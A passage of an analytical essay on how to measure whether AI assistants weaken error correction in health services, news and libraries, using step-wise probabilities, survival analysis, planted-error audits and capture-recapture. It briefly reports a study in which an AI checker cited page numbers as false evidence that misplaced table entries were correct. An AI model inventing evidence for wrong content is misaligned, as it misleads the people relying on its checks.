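Other social networks and messaging apps gained the most, but nearly all the switching came from people who already used such services. People who used only apps owned by Facebook's company hardly switched. Similarly, an outage of AI assistants might send people to a pharmacist mainly if they already knew one. People also spent much of the lost time off their devices, especially in the United States, and tracking software can't show whether someone who put down her phone went to a pharmacy.

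People who expect a service to return can wait for it. In the study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked ten frequent users in South Korea to give up AI for four working days. Some postponed tasks until the study was over. Others turned to search engines or other people, and two said people had been more helpful than AI.

The effect of waiting could be large. Suppose that during an outage, people postpone 60 of every 100 questions, take 25 to another assistant, 12 to a search engine and 3 to a pharmacist. The measured diversion ratio for pharmacists is 0.03. If AI assistants disappeared for good, and people took a fifth of the postponed questions to pharmacists, the ratio would be at least 0.15.

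A health service could get a better estimate by giving a random half of its patients an AI assistant to use before they book an appointment, then comparing the two groups' visits over a year. Many people in the other half would use ChatGPT anyway, so the comparison would understate the effect unless researchers also recorded how much each group used AI.

### Multiplying the four steps

To find out what happens to errors, which none of these methods shows, researchers can return to the four steps of reach, detection, correction and notice. If the chances of these steps are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 respectively, their product is 0.302, so about 30% of errors are put right for the people they misled.

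Now fewer people bring claims to a checker, so the first chance falls to 0.4. Fewer also return to the places that publish corrections, so the last chance falls to 0.5. The product is about 14%, less than half the earlier figure, although checkers are as good as before.

This is a reason to distrust any index of "epistemic resilience" (a society's ability to keep its beliefs accurate under strain) that averages its components. The average of the four chances falls only from 0.75 to 0.65, whereas an index that multiplied them would fall by more than half. The separate figures would be more useful than either index, because a health service that tells too few patients about corrections needs a different remedy from one whose pharmacists miss errors.

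The chance that an error reaches a checker and the chance that the checker then detects it must also be measured on the same errors. Suppose half of all errors are obvious, and both chances are 0.9. The other half are subtle, and both chances are 0.3. Checers then detect 45% of all errors. Someone who measured the two steps on separate samples would find an average of 0.6 for each, multiply them, and wrongly conclude that checkers detect 36%. The safest method is to follow each error in a single batch through every step.

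The share of errors that get corrected can fall even as accuracy improves, for example when a better model makes far fewer errors and its users check less. Anyone who publishes this share should therefore also publish the number of uncorrected errors and, ideally, how many people believe them.

### Adding AI checks to the sum

AI can contribute at each step. Suppose an AI checker reads 90% of the material that contains errors and detects half of the errors in it, or 45% of all errors. After the decline, people detect 32% (0.4 × 0.8). If the AI's detections are independent of people's, the two together detect 1 − (0.68 × 0.55), or about 63%.

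| Who checks, and who tells the people misled | Errors detected | Errors put right for those misled |
|---|---|---|
| People only, before the decline | 48% | 30% |
| People only, after the decline | 32% | 14% |
| People and an independent AI checker | 63% | 28% |
| People and an AI checker that finds all the same errors, plus some others | 45% | 20% |
| People and an independent AI checker, with notice to 95% of those misled | 63% | 54% |

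The independent AI checker almost makes up for the decline. The gain is much smaller if the AI mostly finds errors that people would have found anyway, and false alarms would reduce it too. If editors couldn't keep up with the AI's reports and corrected 60% of the real errors it reported instead of 90%, the 28% would drop to 19%.

The last row shows what AI companies could add by sending corrections to users who received a wrong answer. A newspaper rarely knows who read a false story, but a company that stores its chats can find those users. If companies sent corrections reliably, error-correcting capacity could end up well above its original 30%.

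To know which row applies, researchers should count the errors that only AI finds. That count was zero in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), in which people and AI systems made nine selections of studies for a literature review. Seven of the 316 suitable studies appeared in only one selection, and each time people had made that selection. The task required subtle judgments about concepts, so AI may well add more in work such as checking calculations.

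### How long errors last

The time from error to correction is perhaps the most natural measure. Wikipedia keeps every past version of every page, so researchers can see when a mistake appeared and when somebody fixed it.

*The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,181 Wikipedia citations of retracted scientific papers. About 72% needed repair because editors had added them either before the retraction or afterwards without a warning. These citations went unrepaired for a median of 3.68 years. By October 2024, the pages with unrepaired citations had been viewed more than 250 million times, though most readers probably never looked at the citation.

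In these cases a journal had already detected the problem and retracted the paper, so the delay was in telling Wikipedia's readers. Editors fixed citations faster when a bot had flagged them and more slowly when the retracted paper was highly cited, possibly because a famous paper is harder to challenge.

Shi and colleagues used survival analysis, a method from medical research that accounts for cases still unresolved when a study ends. Leaving those cases out can make correction look much faster than it is. Suppose editors fix four of ten errors after one, two, three and four months, and the other six are still there after a year. The fixed errors last two and a half months on average, but more than half of the ten last over a year. A system that stopped fixing difficult errors would look faster if researchers counted only the ones it fixed.

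For the same reason, the errors compared from year to year should be of similar kinds. If AI tools quickly remove thousands of spelling mistakes, the median time to correction will fall even if false claims about drugs last as long as before.

### Following a correction into AI answers

Researchers can ask AI assistants about something an official body has corrected and see whether they give the original or the corrected version. Gracia (2026) did this with European Union law in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*. When the EU finds a mistake in a law, it publishes a separate correction and leaves the original text online. For example, the French version of a directive on working time originally required employers to keep records for at least one year, and the correction changed this to two.

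Gracia asked five models 59 questions about serious corrections like this, without letting them look anything up. Of the 295 answers, 57% gave neither the wrong version nor the corrected one. Among the rest, 45% gave the wrong version, not much better than chance. Only one answer was a form of "I don't know".

When shown both versions side by side, the models chose the corrected one 53% of the time. When Gracia added the dates and labelled the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time. So they can use a correction if someone tells them which text is the correction. The problem seems fixable, since the EU already publishes the links between laws and their corrections in a form that computers can read.

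The study has several weaknesses. Gracia's company develops the measuring tool, another AI model did nearly all the reading and judging, and assistants that search the web may do much better. Gracia also found no evidence that a legal model had picked up the errors in the legal dataset it was trained on. But the method is cheap enough to repeat every month with current assistants, and it shows that even a careful user who checks the assistant's answer against the original law will find the same mistake there and think she has confirmed the answer.

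Scientific retractions allow a similar test. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers. The models said that 82% to 88% of these papers had not been retracted. These models also ran without web access, and Thelwall notes that online versions can check a paper's status. A fair test of today's assistants should therefore include ordinary web search. It should also use questions that don't mention retraction, because most people who ask about a treatment don't think to ask whether the study behind it has been retracted.

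*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for such tests:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support).

An answer that relies on 20 papers, one of them retracted, scores 0.95. Retractions are so rare that a system citing papers from across science might score about 0.998 without checking for retractions. The score becomes informative on disputed subjects where many papers have been retracted.

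Human readers need to take the same test so that the assistants' results can be compared with theirs. Other researchers cited 53% of the retracted papers in Gracia's sample at least a year after retraction.

The method would also work for product recalls. When a regulator recalls a batch of heart tablets, researchers could ask each assistant and a sample of pharmacies whether the tablets are safe to take, on the day of the recall and again after a week and a month. This would show whether assistants or pharmacies pass on the warning faster. Assistants with web search might well be faster.

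### Planting errors

Nobody knows how many real errors a checker has missed, but researchers can insert errors themselves and count how many the checker misses. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific manuscripts with 145 inserted errors. One error changed a summary to say that a program ran 2.5 times as fast as before, when the reported result was 2.25 times. Others reversed a conclusion or called a result significant when the figure given for it was not.

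In an earlier test, reported in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), an AI system checked a table of facts taken from ten documents. It missed nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed whole rows and columns that researchers had swapped, and it cited page numbers as evidence that the misplaced entries were correct. Current models are much better, but a checker that invents evidence is worse than one that gives none, so an audit should record invented evidence separately.

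An audit also needs material without planted errors, because a checker that flags almost everything would score almost perfectly on planted errors and still be useless. When Thelwall asked three models whether published papers contained "clear errors", one flagged about 97% or more of the papers in each of eight journals.

Even a well-run audit measures detection only for the kinds of error its designers thought of. The sample also needs to be fairly large. If pharmacists catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%, so a second audit would easily miss a moderate decline.

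Planting errors to see whether anyone catches them is hard to do ethically. Nobody should put a wrong dose into a real patient's prescription to test a pharmacist, because the patient could be harmed if the pharmacist misses it. A false story planted on a website could spread before anyone removed it, and assistants might repeat it for years. Researchers could instead send trained actors to pharmacies with invented symptoms and medicines, and cancel any order before a pharmacist dispenses it. At a library, a volunteer could ask a question based on a false premise and see whether the librarian challenges the premise.

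These tests still deceive people at work and take up time they could spend on real customers. It seems reasonable to tell staff that audits will happen during the year, to ask the organisation and an ethics committee to agree to them first, and to report results only for groups. A pharmacist who fears punishment for missing a planted error may become cautious in ways that help nobody. She may also work more carefully while she expects a test, which would make the results look too good.

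Researchers can measure error correction at newspapers without deceiving anyone. They can look for real errors in published articles, send the editor a polite note about each, and record how many the paper corrects and how quickly. Any corrections also make the newspaper more accurate.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many errors two checkers have both missed.

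Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors in a set of articles and another, working separately, finds 30, with 12 in common. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If she finds 30% of all errors, then her 30 errors imply a total of 100:

total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the two reviewers found 58 different errors, so about 42 remain. A common refinement, the Chapman formula, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. It puts the total number of errors at 97, with a plausible range of roughly 65 to 129. One pair of reviewers is therefore enough to give a warning, but not to detect a small change from year to year.

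Software engineers have used the method for decades to estimate how many defects remain after inspectors have read a document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate. With more inspectors, statisticians can relax the simple formula's assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions that allow for differences in how easy errors are to find, in how good checkers are at finding them, or both.

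The estimate is too low if the checkers tend to miss the same errors. If both reviewers in the example had learned from the same textbook and had found 20 of the same errors instead of 12, the formula would give 60 errors instead of 100. They would seem to have found most of the errors because they had looked in the same places.

Thelwall's study shows how large this problem can be, because the true number is known. One model recognised 29 of the 161 retracted papers and another recognised 25, with 22 in common. The formula gives a total of 33, which would mean that the two models together missed only one retracted paper. They actually missed 129.

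Errors in matching have the opposite effect. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how biologists who identify animals from DNA sometimes misread a sample and record an animal that doesn't exist. Nobody catches this "ghost" again, so the population looks too large. Similarly, when two reviewers describe the same mistake in different words, it can be counted as two mistakes. If the person comparing their lists missed 3 of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133.

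AI could distort the method's estimates even where it improves reviewing. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviewers of the same scientific paper now make the same criticisms more often than they used to, though it doesn't establish that AI is the cause. If reviewers increasingly use the same few models, their lists of errors will overlap more and the estimated total will fall, so papers will seem to be improving even if they contain as many errors as before.

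Pairing people with AI may help catch more errors. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), AI reviewers tended to raise the same limitations as one another, while human experts usually raised different ones. GPT-5 found only one of the four errors that a human evaluator found in how papers presented their results, but it also found three that the evaluator missed. Because each found four errors and they shared one, the estimated total would be 16, but an estimate from a single match is little better than a guess.

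### Indicators for health, news and libraries

Measurement could start with one regional health system, one city's news market and one library network. Each needs a measure of lost users and one for each of the four steps.

| | Health system | News market | Library network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Pharmacy consultations and appointments per 1,000 residents | Visits and subscriptions per 1,000 residents | Questions per 1,000 members, with the library's own chatbot counted separately |
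| Reach | Reports of suspected medicine problems that led to action | Readers' messages that pointed out a real error | Questions in which staff found a false claim |
| Detection | Actors who describe a risky combination of medicines | Share of errors in a random sample of articles that the paper knew about | Volunteers' questions with a false premise |
| Correction | Days from first report to new guidance | Share of those errors corrected within 90 days | Days until staff remove or label a retracted or outdated work |
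| Notice | Share of affected patients told within 30 days | Share of the article's readers who saw the correction | Share of past borrowers told |

For the health system, monthly records from 2017 to late 2022, excluding the worst months of the pandemic, would give a baseline from before ChatGPT. Medicines that only hospitals give could serve as a comparison group, because patients rarely decide on their own how to take them. If assistants are weakening checks, reports about over-the-counter medicines should fall relative to reports about hospital medicines.

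Hospital admissions for bad reactions would help researchers tell whether reports fell because checking had weakened or because there was less harm. If admissions fell too, less harm would be the more likely explanation, but if they didn't, that would suggest an erosion of error-correcting capacity. The evidence would count against erosion if consultations fell but useful reports held steady, pharmacists questioned as many of the actors' risky combinations as before, and new guidance came just as quickly.

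Two teams should check a random sample of about 200 newspaper articles each quarter and use capture-recapture to estimate how many errors both teams missed. A newspaper's own count of corrections is almost useless as a measure of error-correcting capacity, because it falls both when the paper makes fewer mistakes and when it stops looking for them. The teams can build a baseline the same way from archived 2021 articles and any corrections attached to them. Some old claims will be harder to check now, so the teams should stick to facts that leave a record, such as dates, votes and budgets.

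Researchers could compare newspapers that rely heavily on search engines for visits with those whose readers mostly arrive through subscriptions and newsletters. If AI answers are eroding correction, the first group should have got worse at correcting errors since AI Overviews arrived. If the newspapers that lost the most visits still correct as large a share of their errors as they did in 2021, that would be evidence against erosion. The study would have to include towns whose newspaper has closed, or the results would describe only the newspapers that survived.

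Library networks have the weakest baseline, because existing statistics leave out much of what matters. But a network that plans to introduce its own assistant could add it to branches in random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting. For two weeks each season, staff could record each question's subject, whether the reader had already asked an AI assistant, and whether the question contained a false claim. This would measure only the effect of the library's assistant, since readers at every branch can use ChatGPT. If branches with the assistant answered fewer questions but caught as many false claims per 1,000 members and removed outdated works just as quickly, that would be evidence against a loss of error-correcting capacity.

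In all three places, researchers should decide and publish beforehand how large a fall would matter. Otherwise they may take a small study that detects no fall as evidence that there was none. If about 30% of errors are currently corrected, it takes roughly 160 errors in each round to rule out a fall of 10 percentage points, and about 650 to rule out a fall of 5. A single health system may not find that many in a year, so several would have to pool their results.
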